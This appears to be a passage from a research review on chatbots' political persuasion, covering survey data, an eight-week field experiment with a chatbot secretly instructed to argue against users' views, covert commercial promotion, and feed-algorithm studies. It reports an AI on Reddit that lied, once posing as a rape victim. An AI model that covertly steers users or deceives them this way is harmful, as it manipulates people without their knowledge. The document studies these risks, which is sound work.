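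People seem most likely to converge on a chatbot's own view when they know little about a subject and the chatbot's information leans consistently one way. Prior exposure to ranked-choice voting made people less susceptible to both slanted information and a sycophantic tone. People's views seem most likely to harden when they already have a firm opinion, the chatbot selects facts to support it, and they don't realise that it would select opposing facts for someone on the other side. Contradicting such people could also make them hold their views more firmly, as Wise and colleagues suspected in their defence-spending experiment, but the evidence for this is weak.

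A new war could produce both effects. Someone who asks what the fighting is about may adopt the chatbot's account, while someone who already blames one side may get more reasons to blame it.

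## How many people could be reached, and how often?

ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people on Earth, but few people use chatbots to follow the news. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) attributes the user count to an interview with Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products.

The best international figures on chatbot use for news are in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report. According to the University of Oxford, almost 100,000 people across 48 markets answered the online survey behind the report. One in ten respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% in 2025, but only 1% called chatbots their main news source.

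| Group | Weekly use of chatbots for news |
|---|---|
| Everyone surveyed | 10% |
| Youngest age group | 17% |
| Oldest age group | 5% |
| Heaviest news consumers | 18% |
| People who get news once a day | 7% |
| Very left-wing people | 16% |
| Very right-wing people | 15% |

The people most likely to get news from a chatbot already follow the news closely, and many have strong political views. Such people are usually hard to persuade.

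Most of the growth in chatbot use for news came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from Southern and Eastern Europe. In Britain and the United States, it did not rise, according to Press Gazette. Asking follow-up questions was the most common use in 33 of 45 markets, but in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, judging whether a source is reliable was among the more common uses. A slanted chatbot could therefore affect which newspapers people believe, as well as what they think about a particular story.

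These figures cover only standalone chatbots. Google also shows AI-written summaries above many search results, though it restricts them for breaking news. Someone who searches for the background to a war may read an AI's account of it without opening a chatbot.

### How often public affairs come up

Companies can count conversations instead of relying on people's memories, as surveys do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. Velez and colleagues also logged what people discussed in their eight-week field experiment, which the next section covers.

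| Subject | Share of conversations | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% | Claude |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | Claude |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | Claude |
| Economic problems | 1.8% | Field experiment |
| The 2026 midterm elections | 0.74% | Field experiment |
| The war in Iran | 0.7% | Field experiment |
| Immigration | 0.3% | Field experiment |
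| Abortion | 0.04% | Field experiment |

The share of conversations counted as political depends heavily on the definition. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data from April and May 2026, found that only about 0.5% of American conversations were about politics, about the same share as home furnishing. It counted conversations by their main subject, while Anthropic's 5.75% includes any that touched on politics, such as a student's essay on public policy. Only 3% of the political conversations in the April and May data ended in advice or a recommendation.

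The shares also change quickly with events. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The share about elections had risen roughly tenfold in six weeks. People were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide on judicial races and ballot measures than on prominent contests. Most voters know little about judicial candidates, so a chatbot's answer could matter more in those races.

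None of these logs covers the first days of a war, when interest might rise just as fast.

### From conversations to people

A subject that takes up 0.7% of conversations can reach far more than 0.7% of people, because each person has many conversations. The 3,160 participants in the field experiment had 202,521 conversations during the eight weeks, or about 64 each. If 0.7% of those were about the war in Iran, and everyone were equally likely to raise it, the share of people who raised it at least once would be

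$$1 - (1 - 0.007)^{64} \approx 0.36$$

The true share is probably lower, because some people bring up a war repeatedly and others never do. In the experiment, the chatbot mentioned a universal basic income in about 3.4% of conversations with the people it was trying to persuade. If those mentions had been spread evenly, they would have reached almost 90% of those people, but they reached only 60%. Similar unevenness would lower the figure for Iran to between 25% and 30%.

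The participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so they don't represent casual users well. Someone who has one conversation a week would have about a 5% chance of bringing up the war over eight weeks.

Even so, the number of conversations worldwide could be very large. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had just one conversation a week, and 0.7% of those were about Iran, there would be 8.4 million conversations about the war every week. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* argues that even a small share of the activity on such a heavily used platform can affect elections. It notes that Facebook's executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what people saw in their feeds.

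### How far could national opinion move?

Suppose every major chatbot's answers about the war in Iran leaned the same way. The formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of how much this would shift American opinion over eight weeks. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to surveys cited in the same analysis. The estimate also assumes that a quarter of those users ask about the war, that each person who asks moves 3 points, and that 40% of the movement lasts.

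$$0.5 \times 0.25 \times 1 \times 3 \times 0.4 = 0.15 \text{ points}$$

The 3-point figure is slightly less than the shift that a chatbot with no assigned view produced in the experiment on feminism. The 40% figure is roughly the share of the effect that remained after a month in the British experiments.

Even an average shift of 0.15 points would move about 0.24% of adults across the midpoint of the scale, or roughly 600,000 people in a country of about 260 million adults. This also assumes that opinions follow a bell curve centered on the midpoint, with an SD of 25 points.

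The formula multiplies its factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. The most important factor is therefore the one we know least about. The table changes one assumption at a time. The low and high values are assumptions too.

| Factor | Main value | Low value | Shift (points) | High value | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use a chatbot | 50% | 30% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.24 |
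| Users who ask about the war | 25% | 5% | 0.03 | 75% | 0.45 |
| Answers slanted the same way | 100% | 25% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Movement per person who asks | 3 points | 1 point | 0.05 | 9 points | 0.45 |
| Part that lasts | 40% | 15% | 0.06 | 100% | 0.38 |

The share of users who ask about the war has the widest range. The low end is casual use in a quiet period, and the high end is a crisis that dominates conversation as the midterms did on Election Day. The size of the shift in opinion has the second-widest range.

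No single change raises the estimate to half a point, but several factors could rise together. If three-quarters of users asked about a new war and chatbots moved them by 9 points each, as openly persuasive ones did in Britain, the estimate would be 1.35 points. If repeated conversations also stopped the effect from fading, it would be about 3.4 points. People who fear large effects tend to expect such a combination, while those who expect small effects doubt that a chatbot could argue so forcefully with so many people without anyone noticing.

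### Why a common slant doesn't average out

Chatbots also make mistakes that don't favour either side. Suppose a million people each move 3 points after reading a flawed answer, but chance decides the direction. Most of the movement cancels out, and the average typically shifts by about

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}} = 0.003 \text{ points}$$

If a million people all move 3 points in the same direction, the average moves 3 points. Adding more people reduces the random error in the average but not the shared slant.

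It matters that a few companies supply most chatbots, because people who use the same chatbot get answers shaped by the same training and system prompt. When people learn about a war from friends, newspapers and politicians, the errors partly offset one another because those sources disagree. Competition between chatbots helps only if they lean in different directions. In Chupilkin's audit, models from three companies, taken together, favoured Ukraine in every language tested, though a shared lean may also mean that they all have the facts right.

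### The problem of getting attention

Anyone who wants to persuade people with a chatbot must first get them to talk with it, which Simon counts among the main obstacles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that people's willingness to take part in an experiment suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly, which a canvasser can't assume about people who answer the door. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread.

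A small test supports this. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Zhongren Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw an ad, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

The argument is weaker for the companies that run chatbots, because they already have their users' attention. But most users come for help with work or homework, so the company has to wait for a political question or have the chatbot bring up politics.

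Researchers in Zurich secretly had an AI post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), the AI's accounts seem to have changed more minds than about 98% of human users did. The AI also lied, in one case posing as a rape victim. Linch still concludes that AI has had much less influence in the world than laboratory results suggest. The Reddit result is consistent with that, because everyone who started a discussion there had asked to be persuaded.

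### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen's team also produced the cost estimate in the first section, which put the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot (Simon gives the top figure as $75) and $100 with conventional video advertisements. The estimate is based on the team's immigration experiment, in which a chatbot and a video had each raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points when participants answered again five weeks later.

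The researchers divided the cost of a chatbot conversation by that 5%. A conversation cost $3.68 with unpaid volunteers recruited through Meta, $2.64 with people offered $1, and $2.39 on Prolific, which gives about $74, $53 and $48 respectively.

For the video, they assumed that an advertisement in ordinary life would have only 1% of its effect in the experiment, because viewers pay less attention. That reduces the effect to 0.05 percentage points. At $50 per thousand views, the cost per persuaded voter is

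$$\frac{50 / 1000}{0.0005} = 100 \text{ dollars}$$

The 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts the team consulted. Their median guess was 14%, which would lower the cost to about $7. The researchers also assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect outside the experiment. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on how much of each effect remains outside the experiment, and it doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

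The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result. The experiment measured support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees, and someone who changes their mind about that may still vote for the same party.

Reaching more people is also a problem. Prolific had only about 110,000 active American users, of whom an estimated 5,500 could be persuaded. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults might persuade 57,000 voters, and a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million people might persuade about 21,000. The Meta and YouTube estimates are almost the same as a share of the people shown an advertisement, at 0.044% and 0.05%. The researchers concluded that conventional advertising was easier to expand, but warned that this could change as more people use chatbots.

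### Campaign chatbots and covert operations

A few campaigns used AI chatbots to text with voters before the 2026 midterms. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that 1.7% of the voters one campaign contacted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, contacting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of an hour or more.

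The low reply rate doesn't show that the method is worse than advertising, although Tadepalli treats it as a failure. If each reply led to a conversation with the 5-percentage-point effect that Chen's team assumed, the campaign would persuade 85 of those 100,000 people. On the same team's figures, an advertisement would persuade 50 if its effect in ordinary life matched the lowest guess, or 700 if it matched the median guess. The campaign's figures measure only engagement, so they don't show whether any voter changed their mind.

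Covert foreign operations have apparently had even less success. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on groups in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT for propaganda. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how widely an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

That is good evidence that being able to produce text easily doesn't guarantee an audience. But OpenAI can report only the operations it caught using its models, and the most successful ones may be better hidden or use open models. Most of these groups also seem to have written posts rather than held the long conversations that are most persuasive in experiments.

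Companies' own figures suggest that misuse is rare on their services, though these figures have the same blind spot. In its September sample, Anthropic found that about 0.002% of conversations (about five in 250,000) broke its rules on elections. Earlier in 2026, the company also reported testing whether its models could carry out influence campaigns. With their safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, two models completed more than half the tasks but would still have needed substantial human direction.

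### Do the midterm results show that AI persuasion failed?

*How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (October 2025) predicted that one party, probably the Republicans, would use AI much more than the other, and that this could give it a systematic advantage. Republicans do seem to have used it much more. According to Tadepalli, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Yet the Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had worked, there would have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed.

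The results are evidence against a huge effect, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Suppose the AI advertisements persuaded one voter per $100, as conventional ones did in Chen's estimate. The Republicans' spending would have won over about 1.7 million people and the other side's about 0.2 million, a net Republican gain of 1.5 million. If about 110 million people voted, that is 1.4% of voters. A four-point polling error could easily hide an effect of that size.

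The error could have many causes besides persuasion. Pollsters may have misjudged who would vote, or undecided voters may have reacted to the economy or the candidates. Without AI, the Republicans might have done even worse. The argument also applies only to the last days of the campaign, because earlier polls would already include any voters the advertisements had won over by then.

The same reasoning could support the opposite conclusion. Someone who believes that chatbots lean left could point to the surge in election questions on Election Day and credit chatbots with the Democrats' late gains. The polling error fits that explanation as well as Tadepalli's, so it doesn't establish either.

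Most of the money also went on AI-generated advertisements rather than conversations with chatbots. Voters can ignore an advertisement and can't question it, so the failure of these advertisements would reveal little about whether conversations persuade people. Comparing districts with heavy and light AI spending wouldn't show whether AI persuades voters either, because campaigns tend to spend most where they expect a close race.

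## What happened when a chatbot secretly argued with its users for eight weeks?

The users' views changed slightly. Velez and colleagues gave American voters a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. After eight weeks, the voters' attitudes had shifted by an average of 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot shifted the attitudes of similar people about ten times as far.

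### How the experiment worked

In June and July 2026 the researchers emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a chatbot the team had built. It resembled a commercial product, with web search, voice conversations and a choice between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants had about four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

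For 1,422 people, the chatbot received the hidden instruction on 5 August. It could bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation led to it. It argued against basic income with supporters and for it with opponents. Another 1,106 people used the unmodified chatbot throughout. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but their final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

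The researchers chose basic income as the topic because everyday questions about jobs, taxes and bills gave the chatbot many chances to bring it up. They also expected attitudes to be easy to change, since it isn't a major election issue and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas.

Even so, the chatbot was slow to raise the subject. In the first week, it mentioned a basic income to 29% of the people it was meant to persuade in favour and 16% of those it was meant to persuade against. In September the researchers added a lead story to the platform's daily digest and then a set of suggested conversation starters, both chosen to create more openings. All three groups got these features, so the comparison between groups is still fair, but without them the chatbot would probably have raised a basic income with fewer than the 60% of people it eventually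 reached.

### A tenfold difference

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Median words about a basic income per persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Increase in feeling that it was biased (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

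The effect of the hidden persuasion is only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had preregistered a test for movement in one direction only. Uneven dropout is unlikely to have affected the result, since 81% of each group answered the final survey.

The models themselves were able to persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 people on Prolific, one open conversation about a basic income shifted attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

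### Why the hidden argument did so little

The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people the chatbot never tried to persuade. Merely mentioning a basic income was not always persuasion, because the chatbot sometimes hedged or failed to take its assigned side. It argued that side at least once with 44% of the group. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised this share by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate for the people the chatbot actually reached:

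$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067 \text{ SD}$$

The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. The calculation assumes that the instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. If the hedged mentions also changed opinions, a proper argument had a smaller effect than this.

The people the hidden argument reached moved about a fifth as far as those in the open conversation, so it did not fail only because it rarely came up. Its failure to reach half of the participants explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap, which leaves a factor of five unexplained.

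Some of the remaining difference is probably due to the effect fading over time. People in the open conversation answered the attitude questions immediately afterwards, while people in the hidden group might have last heard the argument weeks before. About 24% of respondents had a conversation with an opening to bring up a basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey. For them, the average effect was 0.099 SD, and the estimate for those the chatbot had reached was 0.14 SD. When the researchers included everyone with an opening in the previous seven days, these figures fell to 0.059 and 0.087 SD.

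At face value, fading accounts for another factor of two, and a weaker argument accounts for the remaining factor of about two and a half. This division is rough because people who happened to discuss money just before the survey were not a random sample, and the chatbot didn't necessarily use every opening.

The hidden argument was certainly weaker. A typical persuasive conversation contained about a quarter as many words about a basic income as the open one did, and they were an aside in an answer about something else. Length also mattered in the expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. If persuasion were proportional to the number of words, 54 words would produce a shift of about 0.09 SD, which is within the margin of error for the people reached. But those people had an average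 of 2.7 such conversations, so the effects of the repeated asides don't seem to have accumulated.

### Would more exposure have helped?

Velez and colleagues tested whether having more persuasive conversations produced a larger effect. They used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot to argue its case. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger. Weekly surveys also showed no clear increase in the effect over the eight weeks.

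This is weaker evidence than it seems. The average participant had 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved 0.034 SD. The most exposed third had only one more conversation than the least exposed third, so even if every conversation had the same effect, the two groups would differ by about 0.03 SD, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. The weekly surveys had a similar problem, because exposure increased slowly until the new features arrived in September. The experiment shows that one or two persuasive conversations have little effect, but it didn't test the effect of many more, such as twenty.

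### An earlier test with a larger effect

An appendix to the paper describes a pilot that gives more reason for concern. From 21 to 29 July, while participants were still getting used to the chatbot, the researchers gave it hidden instructions to argue to some of them that social media is good for mental health and to give others a balanced account. The instructions applied only if the user brought up social media.

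After little more than a week, the one-sided version had moved attitudes 0.17 SD towards its position, compared with the balanced version. This is five times the effect in the main experiment and, like that effect, is an average over everyone assigned, whether or not they ever mentioned social media. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and it then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks. By nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

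This instruction gave the chatbot much more freedom than the one about a basic income. The chatbot could argue at length, play down harms that users mentioned, and steer web searches towards favourable sources. The clearest changes were in users' beliefs about the harms of social media. Users became less likely to agree that scientists consider it harmful to mental health, and a difference of about 0.1 SD on that question remained in most of the later surveys.

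The researchers had not registered the pilot in advance, and they were paying participants to complete tasks on the platform at the time, so the conversations may not have been typical. But the pilot shows that a chatbot can covertly change opinions in a setting close to ordinary use. It also suggests that the weak result for a basic income was due in large part to the form of the argument, since the same team ran both tests on the same platform with many of the same people.

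### What hidden steering could cost a company

A company that secretly used its chatbot for persuasion would risk losing customers. In the main experiment, people with the altered chatbot were less willing than people with the unmodified one to keep using their chatbot or to recommend it to a friend. Each difference was 0.11 SD, or about a seventh of a step on a five-step scale. People with the altered chatbot also felt slightly more strongly that it was biased and trying to persuade them.

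These differences were only narrowly significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Neither trust in the chatbot nor the number of messages people sent fell detectably. But the researchers were paying people $4 a week to keep using the chatbot, which gave annoyed users a reason to stay. A real customer would lose no money by switching to another chatbot, but might not bother over such a slight irritation.

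Hiding the argument also gained the operator little, because it reduced persuasion almost as much as it reduced suspicion. Compared with the open conversation, the hidden argument had about a tenth of the effect on users' opinions and about a twelfth of the effect on their sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

Users would probably like openly persuasive replies less. The researchers took 437 messages that had led the chatbot to mention a basic income, generated new replies under the openly persuasive instruction, and used a reward model to predict which replies users would prefer. The covertly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations (SD) higher on average. The gap was 0.76 SD when the openly persuasive reply mentioned a basic income, and there was no difference when it didn't. These scores only predict what users would like, so they are weaker evidence than the survey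 answers.

In a contrasting case from shopping, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". With an ordinary search engine that placed those titles near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also instructed to conceal the promotion, 40.7% did, and participants' accuracy at identifying the promoted books was below 10%.

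Concealment cut the chatbot's advantage over search roughly in half, from 39 percentage points to 18, but the effect was still large. Chatbot users were also more satisfied than search users. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who chose to keep their book instead of taking $1 fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted titles.

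Participants in the book experiment had asked for a recommendation, probably had no firm view of most of the books, and chose one straight away. A voter who asks for help with a household budget hasn't asked for advice on a basic income and may already have an opinion of it. Velez and colleagues compared a hidden aside with an open debate, so they changed both whether the persuasion was concealed and what form it took. The book experiment suggests that concealment alone may explain only a small part of the tenfold gap they found, although choosing a book is very different from changing a political opinion.

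### Conditions that helped or hindered the chatbot

Several aspects of the experiment probably made hidden persuasion easier than usual. People's views on the subject are fairly loosely held, and the payments and added features led to more conversations and more chances to persuade than ordinary use would. The researchers expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

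Other features of the experiment limited the chatbot's influence. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild and didn't feed the chatbot biased sources. They also gave the models no extra training in persuasion, which had made some models more persuasive in the British experiments. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material, which could have made them wary. A company whose customers have relied on its chatbot for years might have more influence. The effect did appear larger among the heaviest users, but most differences between subgroups could be due to chance.

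The sample was also more Democratic and more politically engaged than the electorate. About 52% of participants were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of all registered voters in the three states.

Nobody knows how long either effect lasted, because the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks after the first when the hidden effect proved so small. If the open conversation's effect faded as the British effects did, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, only four times the hidden effect at the end of the eight weeks. The hidden effect would presumably fade too once the instruction was removed, but a company could leave the instruction in place.

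### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments using openly persuasive conversations probably overstate chatbots' influence, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations. The main experiment supports this for a chatbot that has to wait for a chance to make its case in passing. Applying the 9.4-point average from the British experiments to every chatbot user would greatly overestimate the effect.

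Others had already raised this objection. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* had separated receiving a message from accepting it, and the UK AI Security Institute, which worked on the British experiments, had raised the same problem. People who regularly take paid surveys may also be easier to persuade. Voters in the field experiment moved 0.36 SD in an open conversation, compared with 0.56 and 0.82 SD in the Prolific test. But the two tests weren't identical, and the voters had just spent eight weeks on the platform.

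The conclusion is much less convincing for subjects that users bring up themselves. The social media pilot and the book experiment both found a considerable effect in that situation. Biased autocomplete, described earlier, also changed the opinions of people who were already writing about an issue. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Users didn't have to agree to a debate in any of these cases.

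The paper appeared on 30 November 2026, and there seems to be no published reply yet. Its results support Simon and Tadepalli's earlier arguments that getting people's attention is difficult. They also show a problem that neither emphasised, that a short aside rarely changed someone's mind even when the chatbot had their attention and found an opening.

### Would the result be the same for a war?

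A chatbot has fewer chances to persuade users about a war than about the economy, because people bring up wars less often. But when they do, they are often asking a question about the war, and the chatbot can slant its whole answer. The social media pilot is closer to this situation than the main experiment is.

For a rough upper estimate, suppose a one-sided chatbot moved its users' views of a war by 0.17 SD, as in the pilot, or about 4 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25. If half of adults used such a chatbot, national opinion would move by about 2 points while the instruction was in force, far more than the 0.15 points estimated in the previous section. The true figure would probably be lower, because many people take their view of a war from their party, and news reports would contradict a slanted chatbot every day.

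In the main experiment the chatbot opposed whatever each person believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents of a basic income partly cancelled out. A government or company with an interest in a war would push everyone the same way, which could move the national average. But many users would already agree with the chatbot, and their views could shift less, so even 0.034 SD might be too high an estimate for such a campaign.

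Velez and colleagues suggest audits as a way to catch covert persuasion. In one of their tests, the hidden instruction made the chatbot bring up basic income in 23 to 30 of its replies to 100 opening messages, depending on which side it was arguing. An auditor who compared those replies with an unmodified chatbot's would soon notice. A slanted answer about a war is harder to catch, because the user asked about it and nothing in the reply looks out of place. The auditor would have to judge which facts the chatbot had left out, and people on opposite sides of the war may disagree about that.

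## How does a chatbot's influence differ from that of a social-media feed?

A feed influences people by choosing which of other people's posts they see, while a chatbot writes its own text, usually in reply to a question. Researchers have run much larger field experiments on feeds than on chatbots. Most of the feed experiments detected no political effects. But an experiment on X shifted views of the war in Ukraine, and one that used TikTok videos shifted views of China.

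### How a recommender ranks posts

A recommender, the algorithm that chooses and orders a feed, starts with a pool of posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It uses past behaviour to predict how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it or share it. It then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. With only two actions, the calculation would be

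$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}} \times p_{\text{like}} + w_{\text{reply}} \times p_{\text{reply}}$$

Suppose a company ranks posts by giving a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A photograph of a bridge, with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, scores 0.3. An angry post about a foreign government, with a 10% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, scores 0.6. The angry post appears first, even if nobody at the company favours anger or has any opinion of that government.

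X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts they follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that in 2023 the average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. A separate experiment, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that people thought worse of their political opponents after reading tweets chosen for engagement than after reading them in chronological order.

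### Other people's posts and a chatbot's answers

A feed's recommender can only pick from what people have already posted, whereas a chatbot can write a reply to a reader's doubt in seconds. Feeds have other strengths, such as videos and first-hand accounts from people living through a war.

A feed also shows people subjects they didn't ask about. In an experiment on X described below, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about a third, or roughly 50, concerned politics or social issues. The researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained very little politics, so ordinary users probably see fewer. Still, participants in the eight-week chatbot experiment had only about 64 conversations each, and few of those were political. The chatbot's advantage is that someone who has asked a question will probably pay attention to the answer.

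Social-media posts are usually public, so opponents can reply and journalists can quote them. A chatbot's answer normally reaches one person, so nobody else can object. This could matter because people rarely form opinions alone. In *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, Badouard (2026) cites the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, who argued in the 1950s that the media influence most people indirectly, through a few "opinion leaders" in each social group who follow the news and discuss it with the others. A feed keeps some of this social influence because it shows what friends think and how many people approve. A chatbot has no friends or followers to vouch for it, so its authority depends on seeming knowledgeable.

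It can also be harder to tell who influenced a chatbot's answer. Many people have learned to scroll past advertisements, but Schneier, in *AI and the Evolution of Social Media*, points out that users can't easily tell whether a chatbot recommends a product on merit or because the manufacturer paid. The e-book experiment in the previous section supports this, since few participants could identify the titles that a chatbot was secretly promoting.

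Only the company that runs a feed or chatbot has a full record of what each user saw. Outsiders can read most social-media posts, but they can't see which ones reached whom. Gauthier and colleagues paid some participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly, but other users' conversations are private, and the answers may depend on what the chatbot has stored about the user.

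### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Meta and outside academics ran the largest feed experiments together around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that, on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and uncivil content fell by almost half. But users' political knowledge, opinions on issues and affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one) did not change significantly.

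Two other experiments had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 users in which cutting content from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Another team removed reshared posts from some people's feeds. Those people knew slightly less about the news, but their opinions were no different.

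Meta's involvement has raised doubts about this research. Michael Wagner, the academic who assessed the partnership, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X users could choose their own feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could estimate the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows both effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers for shifts in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

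| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on also made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching it off had no statistically significant effects.

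The researchers suggest this asymmetry arises because people follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them afterwards. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm were following more conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds. This could explain why the Meta experiments found no effect, since their participants had used an algorithmic feed for years before the researchers took it away. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The results also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and apply to one platform at one time.

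The 0.12 SD shift on Ukraine is 3 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25. The earlier estimate for chatbots and the war in Iran assumed that only a quarter of chatbot users asked about the war, and that each of them moved by the same 3 points. The shift on X is an average over everyone assigned to the algorithm, including people who ignored posts about Ukraine or went back to their old feed.

### Reranking hostile posts

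*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a more specific change during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used an LLM to identify posts in their X feeds expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

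People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a comparison group with an unaltered feed. Those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder than their own comparison group. The researchers equate each shift to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between parties in the United States. The margins of error were about 2 points, so the true effects could be close to zero or around twice as large.

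The two changes had similar effects, although one cut exposure by 91% and the other raised it by 23%. Adding a few hostile posts to a feed may therefore matter more than we would expect from their number, but the margins of error are so wide that the similarity could be a coincidence. Participants also reported more anger and sadness while reading feeds with more hostile posts, but not in the survey afterwards.

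### TikTok videos and views of China

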